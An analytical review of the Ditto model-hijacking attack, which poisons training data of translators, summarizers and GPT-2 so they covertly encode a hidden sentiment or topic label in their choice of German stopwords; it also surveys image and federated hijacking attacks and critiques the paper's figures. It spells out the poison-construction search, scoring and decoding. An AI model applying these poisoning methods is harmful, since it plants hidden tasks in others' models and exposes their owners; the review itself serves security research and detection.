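# The Two-in-One (Ditto) attack: training text generators to perform a hidden second task

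## What model hijacking is and what an attacker gains from it

Ditto is a way of poisoning the training data of a text generator, such as a translator or a summarizer, so that the finished model also performs a second task for the attacker. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) tested it on an English-to-German translator. The poisoned translator still translated about as well as a clean one. But when it translated a sentence from a film review, it used more words from one set of small, common German words if the sentence was favourable, and more from a different set if it was not. Someone with both word lists could count these words to tell whether the sentence was favourable, and would be right about 85% of the time, while other readers would see only a German sentence.

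Model hijacking is poisoning a model's training data so that the model also performs a different task chosen by the attacker. The task the owner wants done, here translation, is called the original task. The attacker's hidden task, here sorting sentences into positive and negative, is called the hijacking task.

### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

Data poisoning means adding crafted examples to the data on which someone else will train a model. Attackers can do this because few model builders write their own data. Builders crawl the web or take contributions from other parties, and an attacker can leave material where the crawler will pick it up. Much of the security literature uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that aim to make the model worse, for instance by mislabelling examples. Backdoor and hijacking attacks also add crafted examples to the training data, but for other purposes.

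In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and poisons the training data so that any input with the trigger produces a fixed output. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021), which introduced hijacking, treats the backdoor as a special case in which the attacker's task is to give one answer whenever the trigger appears. This is formally correct, but the general attack is useful for a reason that doesn't apply to backdoors, whose output the attacker already knows. A hijacked model gives the attacker a new answer that depends on the content of the input.

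### From disguised images to text

Salem and colleagues hijacked image classifiers. Suppose the victim is training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes (airplanes, birds, trucks and so on), and the attacker wants it to read handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard set. The attacker arbitrarily matches each digit to a different photo class and adds the digit images to the training data under those labels. Later the attacker submits an image of a digit, gets back "airplane", and looks up which digit "airplane" stands for. This crude form of the attack works very well, but anyone who inspects the training data will find thousands of digits labeled as airplanes.

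Hence the Camouflager, a neural network with two encoders and one decoder. One encoder takes the attacker's image $x_h$, the other takes an innocent image $x_o$ that resembles the victim's data, and the decoder produces a blend $x_c$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x_c - x_o \rVert + \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h) \rVert,$$

where $F$ is a late layer of an off-the-shelf image network. The first term keeps the blend close to the innocent photograph pixel by pixel. The second keeps it close to the digit in the features that a neural network extracts. The attacker poisons the data with blends, and afterwards has to pass every query through the Camouflager as well, since the hijacked models read undisguised digits at about 10%, which is chance. Salem and colleagues count that as an advantage, because nobody will stumble on the hidden task by accident.

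The hijacked classifiers identified disguised digits with at least 99% accuracy, both in a CIFAR-10 model and in one trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on its original task fell by half a percentage point. However, the attack needed many poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, 10,000 disguised digits were enough, which is 17% of the combined training set, and the main runs used 40,000, or 44% by the same calculation. Digit recognition is also about the easiest task to hide. When the hidden task was classifying CelebA faces in a CIFAR-10 model, an extended version of the attack reached 73.7% accuracy with 40,000 poisoned images and 63.2% with half as many.

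The Camouflager has no direct counterpart for text. Pixel values are continuous, so an optimizer can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see. Words are discrete, so the usual gradient methods, which improve an input in tiny steps, can't be applied to them directly. Inserting a single word, such as "not", can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. The output differs too, because a translator returns a sentence rather than a class label such as "airplane" that the attacker could look up.

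Si and colleagues therefore left the input unchanged and hid the signal in the output instead. This is possible because a text generator often has several acceptable outputs to choose from. For example, one English sentence has many acceptable German translations, and the attacker can train the model to favor some of them over others.

### What the attacker must be able to do

Ditto's threat model, the statement of what the attacker can and cannot do, is modest. The attacker can add examples to the victim's training data and query a public model that does the same job as the victim's, such as Google Translate or DeepL for a translator. The attacker needs the public model only while preparing those examples, to produce normal-looking outputs to modify, and never accesses the victim model's weights. Once the hijacked model is in service, the attacker sends it unaltered text and counts words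 in the reply. This takes no Camouflager, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal scores, as several later attacks do.

The attack also implicitly requires two other conditions. The poison for a translation model consists of English sentences paired with doctored German translations, so the owner has to keep each pair together when collecting training data. The attacker also has to be able to submit text of their choice to the finished model and see its exact output. Neither condition seems far-fetched for a public translation service that learns from crawled text.

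### Blame and free computing

Salem and colleagues named two harms. Later papers repeat them almost unchanged, as recently as *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The first, accountability, is that the model's owner may take the blame for a service they never meant to offer. Salem and colleagues imagine a harmless image classifier that secretly recognizes faces in pornographic films, or sorts people by sexuality. Si and colleagues imagine a translator that grades how toxic a piece of abuse is, with the attacker running a public competition on it. The second harm, parasitic computing, is that the owner pays to run the model while the attacker uses it for free.

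The papers quote cloud prices to show that the second harm has a financial cost. Salem and colleagues give $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model with Google in Europe. Si and colleagues give $0.05 an hour, plus $5 per 1,000 text records for predictions.

The saving is hard to take very seriously. At 5 cents an hour, running a model all year costs about 440 dollars. The attacker also needs labelled examples of the hijacking task before the attack can start, 63,450 of them in the film-review experiment, and anyone who has those can train a classifier directly. Si and colleagues did this for comparison by fine-tuning BART, the pre-trained language model they also used for the translator, on the same reviews. It scored 94%, about ten points better than the hijacked translator. An attacker who skips the hijacking therefore gets a better classifier sooner, and it is small enough to run on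 an ordinary computer. The saving is more substantial at the per-record price, since a million queries would cost 5,000 dollars, but only if the victim's service is free and nobody notices or caps a million queries from one user.

The trade-off is even less favorable for the image attack, because the attacker runs their own neural network on every query to disguise it. Salem and colleagues list the computation needed to train this network, the Camouflager, among their limitations. They propose reusing it, and found that a Camouflager built for one victim also hijacked a CIFAR-100 classifier, with 99.5% accuracy on the digits. Reuse spreads the training computation across attacks but doesn't reduce the computation per query. Ditto improves on this because counting words takes almost no computation.

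The accountability argument does not depend on saving money, and it is the better of the two. In *Vera Verto*, Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) call accountability the main threat from hijacking. They add that the hidden task need not work well, because a model that can do something unethical, even badly, might still get its owner into trouble, and one successful example might be enough.

Still, the argument rests on imagined scenarios, and Ditto complicates them because its translations don't reveal a second task until someone produces the word lists. An accuser would have to publish the lists or explain where they came from, and lists that the owner never had are themselves evidence of tampering. In the competition scenario, the owner would presumably hear about the contest soon after the contestants did and could take the model down. Embarrassment seems likely in such a case, but legal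 liability is much less obvious. The attacker does gain a public service that runs under somebody else's name, which a classifier at home could not provide.

### Later variations

Most of the later attacks still involve images but change either what the attacker hides or how much access the attacker needs. *Vera Verto* hides text tasks in image classifiers. Its "Blender" turns a sentence into image-like features and merges them with a photograph. With 5,000 such images, equal to 8.3% of the clean data in the CIFAR-10 test, the hijacked classifiers sorted Sogou news articles into five topics with 94–95% accuracy. They predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with only 65–68% accuracy, but this was within about four points of a classifier trained directly on far more data.

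The objection that hijacking saves the attacker little is strongest for this attack. The front end of the Blender is BERT, a language model that the attacker first fine-tunes on the hijacking task. The attacker then removes its last layer and runs the rest on every query. The attacker has therefore built nearly all of a text classifier and uses the victim's model only for the final step.

Shi and colleagues hijack models through the supply of data. The victim downloads a distilled dataset, a tiny synthetic set made to stand in for a large one, and fine-tunes a model on it. Fifty images per class were enough for over 96% accuracy on ten-class hijacking tasks. They present this as hijacking with the fewest samples. The count is correct, but in the basic set-up those images are the victim's entire training set. Mixing in real data had little effect on the hidden task until it made up more than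 70% of the total.

Poisoning works poorly in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. Salem and colleagues had suggested federated learning as a natural setting for hijacking. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, tested it with 50 participants. Poisoning attacks ended with success rates of only about 5–22%, because updates from honest participants largely erased the hidden task. The attacker poisoned the model at round 150 of 200 and only honest updates followed, so a participant who poisons persistently might do better. The paper's own attack leaves the shared model unchanged and alters the attacker's queries instead. The attacker computes one overlay, or "cloak", for each class of the hijacking task, tries every cloak on the image, and picks the class for which the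 model is most confident. With a CIFAR-10 model, this reached a success rate of 92.75% on MNIST digits, using nine queries per digit.

The earlier image attacks were limited because a classifier with ten outputs can directly distinguish at most ten classes. In *CAMH*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a layer that converts the victim model's ten scores into however many classes the attacker wants. The attacker trains this layer together with the model and then keeps it private. He, Chen and colleagues say that Ditto has the same limit, which seems wrong, because a translator's output isn't restricted to a fixed list of classes. Their method also requires far more access than poisoning does. The attacker must control the whole training process, as a hired contractor or a seller of ready-made models might, and later see the model's raw scores. In most tests, the hijacked model kept over 85%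 of the accuracy of a model trained only for the hidden task. This fell to somewhere above 60% when a ten-class digit classifier was hijacked to classify 43 kinds of traffic sign.

*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) hijacks a deployed model without poisoning or otherwise tampering with it. The attacker feeds the model at least one labelled reference example per class and records its raw scores or internal features. To classify a new input, the attacker finds the reference whose recorded vector is closest and copies its label. With two of the four emotion-recognition models tested, this method picked out the right person from 40 faces more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. An attacker with only one photograph of each person could not train much of a classifier, which seems to weaken the cost objection, but the method also worked to some degree on an untrained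 network with random weights, which anyone can generate for free.

Ghorbel and colleagues also describe a case in which the model's owner is the hijacker. A company or public authority buys an emotion-recognition model from a reputable vendor, points to the vendor when regulators ask, and secretly uses the model's outputs on its camera footage to track members of a minority. The owner already pays for the computing, but hijacking gives it an innocent explanation for running the model.

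## How Ditto hides a label in ordinary text and reads it back

The attacker starts with labelled examples of the hijacking task, here film-review sentences marked positive or negative, and runs each one through a public model. Si and colleagues used Google Translate, or the summarization model Pegasus when they attacked a summarizer. The output is called the pseudo sentence. In the rest of the preparation, the attacker edits it so that it carries the label.

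### Dividing up the stopwords

Each label has its own list of stopwords, called the hijacking token set, and each word on the list indicates that label. For German, Si and colleagues split the 232 German stopwords in NLTK, a standard Python toolkit for language processing, into 116 for "positive" and 116 for "negative". They sorted the words by frequency and then assigned them at random, but they don't explain why they sorted them. Sorting would make no difference to a fully random draw, so presumably they meant to spread the common words evenly between the labels.

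Stopwords make good indicators because they are common in all text, so one more "aber" ("but") is unlikely to attract attention. Lists of ten indicators per label worked about as well as lists of 116. With only one per label, accuracy on the hidden task fell to chance because the most common stopwords appear in most translations anyway. Common nouns and verbs also worked as indicators, though somewhat less well.

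However, stopwords carry meaning. A similar German list, *StopwordsGerman.java* (Frank, 2001), includes "nicht" (not), "kein" (no) and "ohne" (without), any of which can reverse a sentence's meaning. It also lists forms of the same word separately, such as "der", "den", "dem" and "des", which all mean "the". A random split can make "der" a sign of praise and "den" a sign of criticism, although German grammar usually allows only one of them in a given place. The attacker therefore needs to find the edits that do the least damage.

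### Proposing the edits

Ditto gets its suggestions from a masked language model, a network that learns to guess a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained by picking 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of English text and having the network predict them. Seeing both sides matters because the attacker is changing the middle of a finished sentence. A model that reads only from left to right may suggest a word that fits what came before but clashes with what follows. Si and colleagues used a German version of BERT for the translations and an English one for the summaries.

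The attacker tries two operations at every position in the sentence. Replacement blanks out the existing word, and insertion adds a new blank. In both cases, the attacker uses the masked model to suggest words for the blank. Each suggestion produces a slightly different version of the sentence, and the useful versions add an indicator for the right label. The attacker scores all the versions, keeps the best one, and starts the next round from it. The version kept after $T$ rounds is the transformed sentence.

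More rounds strengthen the signal but make the text read worse. Si and colleagues used 5 rounds for SST-2, a set of short film-review extracts averaging 9.4 words. They used 10 for tweets, news items and question-answer pairs, and 25 for IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. In summaries, they edited only the first 30 tokens.

The search keeps only one version of the sentence after each round, so each round makes at most one edit. Si and colleagues list this greedy search among the attack's limitations, because it misses good sentences that need two edits if the first edit looks bad on its own. German has many such cases, since swapping "der" for "die" may be wrong until the noun after it changes too. Si and colleagues suggest beam search, which keeps several versions after each round but takes longer.

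### The score

The score that decides which version survives is a sum of two terms:

$$S = S_{sem} + S_{hij}.$$

The first, $S_{sem}$, measures how close the edited sentence is to the pseudo sentence. The masked language model converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, by averaging its output over all the tokens. If $u$ is the vector for the pseudo sentence and $v$ the vector for the edited one, then

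$$S_{sem} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. (Si and colleagues write the function as "Distance", but the search keeps the highest score, so it has to be a similarity.) The second term is the share of words in the sentence $y$ that belong to $H_l$, the hijacking token set for the correct label $l$:

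$$S_{hij} = \frac{\text{number of words of } y \text{ in } H_l}{\text{number of words in } y}.$$

Without $S_{sem}$, the search would fill the translation with indicators, and the victim's model would learn bad German from it. $S_{hij}$ keeps the hidden signal strong enough for the model to learn and for the attacker to read afterwards. The two scores conflict because an unedited sentence already has the maximum $S_{sem}$ of 1. The first edit can only lower it, and later edits usually lower it further. An edit is worth making only if it raises $S_{hij}$ by more than it lowers $S_{sem}$.

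Replacing an ordinary word with an indicator raises $S_{hij}$ by $1/n$ in a sentence of $n$ words, so the search accepts a greater loss of similarity per edit in shorter sentences. The increase is 0.11 for nine words, about the average for SST-2, and 0.026 for 38 words, about the average for the news items, so the search will accept roughly four times as much loss per edit in the shorter sentence. Insertions raise $S_{hij}$ a little less than replacements because they also lengthen the sentence. If 5 of 17 words are indicators, inserting another gives 6 out of 18, an increase of 0.039, whereas replacing an ordinary word gives 6 out of 17, an increase of 0.059.

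$S_{hij}$ has no penalty for words from the other label's list. Replacing a noun therefore gives the same $S_{hij}$ as replacing an opposing stopword, although the second also removes a vote for the wrong label when the attacker reads the text. In practice, $S_{sem}$ probably makes the search favor replacing stopwords, since swapping one small word for another tends to change the meaning less than deleting a noun.

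### A worked example

One SST-2 sentence is about "which half of dragonfly is worse", the part where nothing happens or the part where something does. *Dragonfly* is presumably the film, but Google Translate rendered it as the insect, so the 17-word pseudo sentence was already slightly wrong before the attacker changed it.

Ditto changed five of them. "Welche Hälfte der Libelle ist schlimmer" becomes "Welche Hälfte jener Libelle wird schlimmer", which changes "the dragonfly" to "that dragonfly" and "is worse" to "becomes worse". Both edits are grammatical. "Der Teil, wo" ("the part where") becomes "den Teil, wenn" ("the part when"), which puts "the part" in the wrong grammatical case. "Oder" ("or") becomes "aber" ("but"), so the sentence no longer offers a choice between two halves. Five rounds should produce five edits, and the other German example that Si and colleagues print also differs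 from its original by five.

Counting the five new indicators gives

$$S_{hij} = \frac{5}{17} \approx 0.29.$$

The true value may be higher, because the formula also counts words on the label's list that were there from the start. Five of the untouched words also appear on Frank's list: "welche", "der", "nichts", "wo" and "etwas". Of these, "der" and "wo" are almost certainly on the opposing list, because the search replaced "der" twice and "wo" once elsewhere in the sentence, and it would have gained nothing by swapping one indicator for another with the same label. The other three could be on either list, so $S_{hij}$ lies between 5/17 and 8/17, or 0.29 and 0.47.

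By the same reasoning, "ist" and "oder" must also have been on the opposing list. Leaving aside the three uncertain words, the pseudo sentence had seven words for "positive" (three of "der", two of "wo", "ist" and "oder") and none for "negative", although the review is plainly hostile. After five edits, the transformed sentence has five words for "negative" and two for "positive".

### Reading the label

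The owner now trains the translator on its normal data plus the attacker's sentence pairs. The choice of small German words in these pairs depends on the sentiment of the English, though the pairs contain no sentiment labels. Ordinary training therefore encourages the model to detect the sentiment, because doing so helps it predict the German.

Later the attacker submits a new English sentence and looks up each word of the translation in the lists. Every indicator adds a weight to the total for its label, and the label with the highest total is the answer. The weight of a stopword $w$ is

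$$F_w = 1 - \frac{\text{count}(w)}{\lvert D_{stopword} \rvert},$$

where $\text{count}(w)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the pseudo sentences and $\lvert D_{stopword} \rvert$ is the number of occurrences of all stopwords there. Si and colleagues wanted a rare stopword to count for more than a common one, since a common one could easily be there by chance.

With invented frequencies, suppose a translation contains four indicators for "negative", each making up 1% of all stopword occurrences, and two stray stopwords from the "positive" list, each making up 4%. The totals are

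$$4 \times 0.99 = 3.96 \quad \text{and} \quad 2 \times 0.96 = 1.92,$$

and the attacker reads "negative". A plain count of four to two gives the same answer.

The list with more words in the translation nearly always wins. A stopword that makes up 5% of all stopword occurrences weighs 0.95, and one that makes up 0.1% weighs 0.999, so a word fifty times rarer counts for only about 5% more. For four words to outweigh five, the five would have to average more than a fifth of all stopword occurrences each, which is hardly possible unless the translation repeats one extremely common word. The weights do little except break ties. Ties could well be frequent in translations of nine or ten words, and the worked example would be a five-five tie if all three uncertain words were on the "positive" list. A logarithmic weight, which search engines have long used, would come closer to the stated aim, because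 the 0.1% word would count for more than twice as much as the 5% word.

### What switches the hidden task on

Si and colleagues call Ditto "triggerless", meaning that the attacker does not alter the input text, either in the poisoned training data or in later queries. An input filter therefore has no trigger or disguise to detect, and only the output contains traces of the attack.

This doesn't show whether the model chooses its small words by sentiment for any text with a recognizable sentiment, or only for text that resembles the poison. The best evidence comes from a test in which Si and colleagues imagined two attackers poisoning the same model, using the same two word lists with opposite meanings. The words that stand for "positive" in the SST-2 poison stand for "negative" in the IMDB poison, and vice versa. If the model learned a single rule for all film reviews, the two sets of poison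 would work against each other.

They barely did.

| Poison | Lists agree | Lists flipped |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDB together: accuracy on SST-2 | 89.68% | 88.65% |
| SST-2 and IMDB together: accuracy on IMDB | 80.47% | 77.84% |

The drop on SST-2 is nine of the 872 test sentences, which could easily be chance. The drop on IMDB is also small, but with 25,000 test reviews it is too large to be explained by which reviews were chosen. Si and colleagues attribute these scores to the translator. That may be a mistake, since 89.68% is exactly what their hijacked summarizer scored with SST-2 alone, but the comparison between the two columns is valid in either case.

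As a control, Si and colleagues gave both imaginary attackers the same dataset, SST-2, and flipped the lists for one of them. Accuracy fell from 84.63% to 49.30%, which is chance. This was almost inevitable, because the same kinds of sentence now came with contradictory answers and nothing in the input could show which answer applied. But it does show that flipping the lists ruins the attack when the inputs are alike. Si and colleagues conclude that in the first test the model could distinguish the two datasets and applied a different rule to each, so the kind of input acted as the cue for the hidden task.

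That conclusion seems right, though the two datasets are very easy to tell apart. Both consist of film reviews, so subject matter does little to distinguish them, but the IMDB reviews average 234 words and the SST-2 sentences 9.4. The SST-2 sentences are also in lower case with odd spaces around the punctuation, as in "nothing 's happening ,", while the IMDB reviews have normal capitals and leftover web formatting. A model could sort most of them correctly from these differences alone, so the test can't show whether it uses the content of a review or only its length and typography.

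The difference matters to an attacker who wants to use the hijacked model on new material. Si and colleagues measured success on held-out examples from the same datasets as the poison, with the same formatting. They report no test on a review sentence typed in the normal way, or on favourable and hostile sentences about something other than films. If the cue is the formatting, the attacker would have to copy the poison's formatting in every query. The attack would still be "triggerless" in the sense that it needs no special words, but the formatting would act as a trigger.

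## How well the hijacked models did both jobs, and how much poison it took

Si and colleagues tested Ditto mainly on three text generators: a translator, a summarizer and a model that continues a passage of text. For the translator, they fine-tuned BART-base, the smaller version of BART, on WMT16, a collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. For the summarizer, they fine-tuned another copy of BART-base on CNN/DailyMail, which has 287,113 news articles with short summaries. The third model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on news articles from CC-News. These models are several generations old, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest.

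Besides the film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB, the hidden tasks came from three other public datasets. TweetEval contains tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. AGnews contains news items labelled with one of four topics: world, sports, business, or science and technology. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so a translation model hijacked for this task has to compare two pieces of text as well as translate them.

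Each hijacked model has two main scores, utility and attack success rate (ASR). Utility is the model's score on its original task, compared with that of a clean model. Translation models are scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Summarization models are scored with ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. GPT-2 is scored with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. ASR is the hijacked model's accuracy on the hijacking task's test set. The name can mislead, because random guessing would have an ASR of 50% on a two-way task.

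| Original task | Hijacking task | Utility, clean → hijacked | ASR | BART trained openly on the hijacking task | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | SST-2 | BLEU 28.47 → 28.16 | 84.63% | 94.38% | about 50% |
| Translation | TweetEval | BLEU 28.47 → 28.52 | 55.34% | 69.14% | about 46% |
| Translation | AGnews | BLEU 28.47 → 29.01 | 93.30% | 95.10% | about 25% |
| Translation | QNLI | BLEU 28.47 → 28.79 | 82.26% | 92.00% | about 50% |
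| Summarization | SST-2 | ROUGE-1 40.39 → 40.47 | 89.68% | 94.38% | about 50% |
| Summarization | IMDB | ROUGE-1 40.39 → 40.40 | 92.66% | 95.49% | about 50% |
| Language modelling (GPT-2) | SST-2 | Perplexity 12.66 → 14.05 | 67.48% | 94.38% | about 50% |

These figures come from the paper's results tables. Its introduction gives slightly different ones for the summarizer, 89.79% and 92.44%.

### The original job

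Hijacking barely affected translation quality. BLEU changed by about half a point at most, and it rose in three of the four cases. The increases may be because the poison is also extra training data. Apart from the altered small words, the AGnews poison consists of 120,000 news items translated by Google.

Poisoning with SST-2 may make translation very slightly worse. Across their tests, Si and colleagues trained fourteen BART-base translators with SST-2 as the only poison. All fourteen scored below the clean model, by an average of 0.22 BLEU points, a difference few owners would worry about. The poison may be responsible, or the one clean model may have scored a little high by chance. The translator with the least poison had the lowest score, 28.05, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the poison were lowering the scores.

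The hijacked summarizers scored within a tenth of a ROUGE-1 point of the clean one, but GPT-2's perplexity rose by 11%. Si and colleagues describe GPT-2's text as slightly less fluent, which seems fair but doesn't quite fit the claim in their abstract that the attack leaves utility intact.

### The hidden job

Raw accuracies are hard to compare when guessing scores 25% on one task and 50% on another, so this comparison uses each model's lead over guessing. On AGnews, the hijacked translator led guessing by 68.3 points, which is 97% of the openly trained BART's 70.1-point lead. The hijacked summarizer had 94% of BART's lead on IMDB and 89% on SST-2, and the translator had 78% on SST-2 and 77% on QNLI.

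TweetEval scores are harder to interpret because the three answers aren't equally common. The tweets come from a 2017 competition described in *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019). According to *You Shall Know a User by the Company It Keeps* (2019), 45.6% of the competition's 62,000 tweets are neutral, 35.6% positive and 18.8% negative, so always answering "neutral" would be right about 46% of the time. The mix in Ditto's 3,000 test tweets may differ somewhat. The hijacked translator beat that 46% by under ten points and BART beat it by more than twenty-three, so the translator's margin was only about 41% of BART's. Si and colleagues say that their hijacked translators clearly beat a random baseline, but a random guess among three classes scores only 33%.

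GPT-2 did about as badly, keeping 39% of the lead on SST-2. Si and colleagues attribute this to the freedom of the task. A translation has to follow its source, whereas a continuation can go in many directions and may never contain a place where the indicators fit. They also doctored only the first ten tokens of each continuation, because they found that doctoring more didn't help. If the attacker counts indicators over the whole continuation, which can run to 128 tokens, most of the words counted are noise.

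A plain classifier gives some idea of how well a hidden task can do when its labels don't have to be encoded in stopwords. Si and colleagues took a BERT model that sorts AGnews items by topic and hijacked it with SST-2 by matching each sentiment to a topic label, much as Salem and colleagues had matched digits to airplanes. It scored 91.28% on the reviews, against 92.32% for a clean sentiment classifier, or nine fewer sentences correct. Its accuracy on news fell from 94.59% to 94.54%. The hijacked translator scored ten points below its own comparison model, so a good part of the label information is probably lost in the stopwords. Training data may also explain some of the gap, because the full SST-2 set would make up 35% of the classifier's training data, a far larger share than in the translator's.

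### What raises or lowers the accuracy

The tests in this part all use the translator and, unless stated otherwise, SST-2. The SST-2 test set has only 872 sentences. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so differences of a point or two between runs mean little. Si and colleagues also report only one run for each setting.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of editing rounds per sentence, from 52.98% with one round to 74.20% with three, 84.63% with the standard five and 88.88% with seven. Ten rounds gave no further gain, at 88.76%. An attacker willing to accept worse German can therefore exceed the standard 84.63%.

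The length of the word lists mattered less. The ASR was 84.63% with the full 116 indicators per label, 87.16% with 50 and 85.89% with ten. These three results differ by at most 22 sentences, too few to say which length is best. Five indicators gave 80.85%, and a single one gave 49.54%. Weaker poison may have contributed to that drop to chance, along with common stopwords turning up everywhere. With one indicator per label, Ditto changed only 22% of the tokens in the poison, compared with 55% for the full lists. Using common verbs as indicators instead of stopwords gave 82.68%, and common nouns gave 77.64%.

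The larger victim model, BART-large, did clearly better on the hidden task. It scored 92.20%, getting 66 more sentences right than BART-base and falling only about two points short of the openly trained BART. Its BLEU score was 30.21, but Si and colleagues report no score for a clean BART-large translator, so we can't tell whether the poison made its translations worse. They expect still larger models to be even easier to hijack, though results from two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

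One translator could also perform three hidden tasks. After training on the SST-2, TweetEval and AGnews poison together, it scored 84.98%, 57.03% and 92.91%, all within two points of the single-task translators. The tasks presumably share the same 232 German stopwords, split into two, three or four lists. The attacker knows which task each query belongs to, so they can still read the answer by using the matching lists. As in the flipped-label tests, the model seems to have distinguished between the datasets. Si and colleagues say the three tasks did not harm utility, but their table for this test has no BLEU scores.

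### The poisoning rate is a hundred times higher than printed

Si and colleagues write that the translator attack poisoned less than 0.02% of the training data. The real share is about 1.4%. They added 63,450 poisoned pairs to 4,548,885 clean ones, so the poison made up

$$\frac{63{,}450}{4{,}548{,}885 + 63{,}450} \approx 0.0138 = 1.38\%.$$

Si and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.0139%, but dividing the number of poisoned pairs by the number of clean ones gives 0.0139, or 1.39%. They evidently added a percent sign without multiplying the fraction by 100. All four rates in their table have this error, in both the preprint and the version published at the USENIX Security conference. A true rate of 0.0139% would have meant about 630 poisoned pairs.

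| Poisoned pairs | Printed rate | Actual share of training data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,450 | 0.0139% | 1.38% | 84.63% |
| 31,725 | 0.00697% | 0.69% | 75.80% |
| 15,863 | 0.00349% | 0.35% | 61.35% |
| 6,345 | 0.00139% | 0.14% | 52.87% |

The correction matters because of the bottom row, where the attack barely worked even with ten times 630 pairs. It succeeded on 461 of 872 sentences (52.87%), and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty. At the top of the table, the ASR was still rising, and the last doubling of the poison added almost nine points. More poison might have helped, but the attacker had already used the whole SST-2 training set.

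The poison's share is smaller when measured in words instead of sentences, because the review extracts average 9.4 English words each, against 21.34 for the clean data. By that measure, the poison is about 0.6% of the English text, which is still thirty times the figure in the paper.

The translator with three hidden tasks took more poison, a total of 229,065 pairs (63,450 + 45,615 + 120,000). That is 4.8% of 4,777,950, but Si and colleagues say it is less than 1%.

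For the other generators they give no rate. If they used the full hijacking sets, the shares were larger again, because the clean datasets are so much smaller:

- Summarizer with SST-2: 63,450 / (287,113 + 63,450) = 18.1%.
- Summarizer with IMDB: 25,000 / (287,113 + 25,000) = 8.0%.
- GPT-2 with SST-2, trained on 90% of 708,241 articles: 63,450 / (637,417 + 63,450) = 9.1%.

This may partly explain why the summarizer learned SST-2 better than the translator did (89.68% against 84.63%). It can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-2 also had far more poison relative to its clean data than the translator did, yet performed much worse.

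At the corrected rate, the share of poisoned data Ditto needs is not unusually small. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a text backdoor that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data poisoned when the attacker could mislabel the poisoned examples, and with 1.5% when the labels had to be correct. Ditto's printed rate is a tenth of the lower figure, but its corrected rate is close to the higher one. That is still a far smaller share than the 17% to 44% in the image attack by Salem and colleagues, although Ditto used more poisoned examples than their main runs did.

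### Newer models and fewer examples

Poisoning can take far fewer examples when the attacker wants something simpler. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on 1,000 harmless examples and ten poisoned ones. The models were all much newer than BART and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers wanted each model to mention a chosen entity, such as Guatemala or a year, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. They tried sixteen versions of the poison on each model. With the version that worked best for each model, 11 of the 12 mentioned the entity in more than 70% of their poems.

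The average success rate across all versions and models was 38.8%, and it was only 22.0% and 12.3% on two other writing tasks. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Most of the runs used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Sun and colleagues compared the methods, LoRA had an average success rate of 43.1%, compared with 4.7% for updating all the weights. The models hijacked in Ditto were also fine-tuned, but on hundreds of thousands or millions of clean examples rather than 1,000.

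Ten examples is far fewer than Ditto's 63,450, but the ten teach a much easier task. They all train the model to mention Guatemala in a poem, which it can learn regardless of what the poem is about. Ditto's examples train the model to favour one set of small words or another depending on whether a sentence is favourable or hostile, so the model must also be able to tell the two apart. The success rates also have different baselines. A model that has learned nothing from the poisoned examples will hardly ever mention Guatemala in a poem, so it scores close to zero, while a translator that has learned nothing from them scores 50% on SST-2.

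In both studies, the attack succeeded more often when each poisoned example carried a stronger signal. When the poisoned texts named a fixed entity five times instead of once, success rose from 26.0% to 57.7%, much as Ditto's ASR rose with more rounds of editing. The studies differ on model size. Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between parameter count and attack success, which is some reason to doubt that Ditto would keep improving with larger victim models. But a signal that depends on understanding the input might well benefit more from a capable model than a fixed mention does.

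Nobody appears to have published that test, or any replication of Ditto. Later hijacking papers, including those by Shi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, credit Ditto with extending the attack to text but deal with images. Ditto is also missing from the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, perhaps because their search required a word such as "poison", "backdoor" or "trigger" in the title or abstract, and Ditto's title and abstract contain none of these. The conference page for the paper by Si and colleagues lists no code, so anyone repeating the experiments may have to rebuild the attack from its written description.

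## Whether the model's owner would notice

The owner of a hijacked translator could notice Ditto in the training data or in the model's translations. Routine testing would not reveal the attack, because the model's BLEU score on its usual test set hardly changes. The owner would have to check how the model translates the kind of text the attacker uses, such as film reviews.

### How normal the translations look

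Si and colleagues tested this with a stealthiness score. They gave each hijacked translator the test inputs of its hijacking task and used BLEU to compare its output with Google Translate's translations of the same text. They scored a clean translator the same way.

| Hijacking task | Clean translator | Hijacked translator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 28.41 | 28.34 | −0.07 |
| TweetEval | 36.31 | 30.95 | −5.36 |
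| AGnews | 18.40 | 34.66 | +16.26 |
| QNLI | 15.89 | 31.74 | +15.85 |

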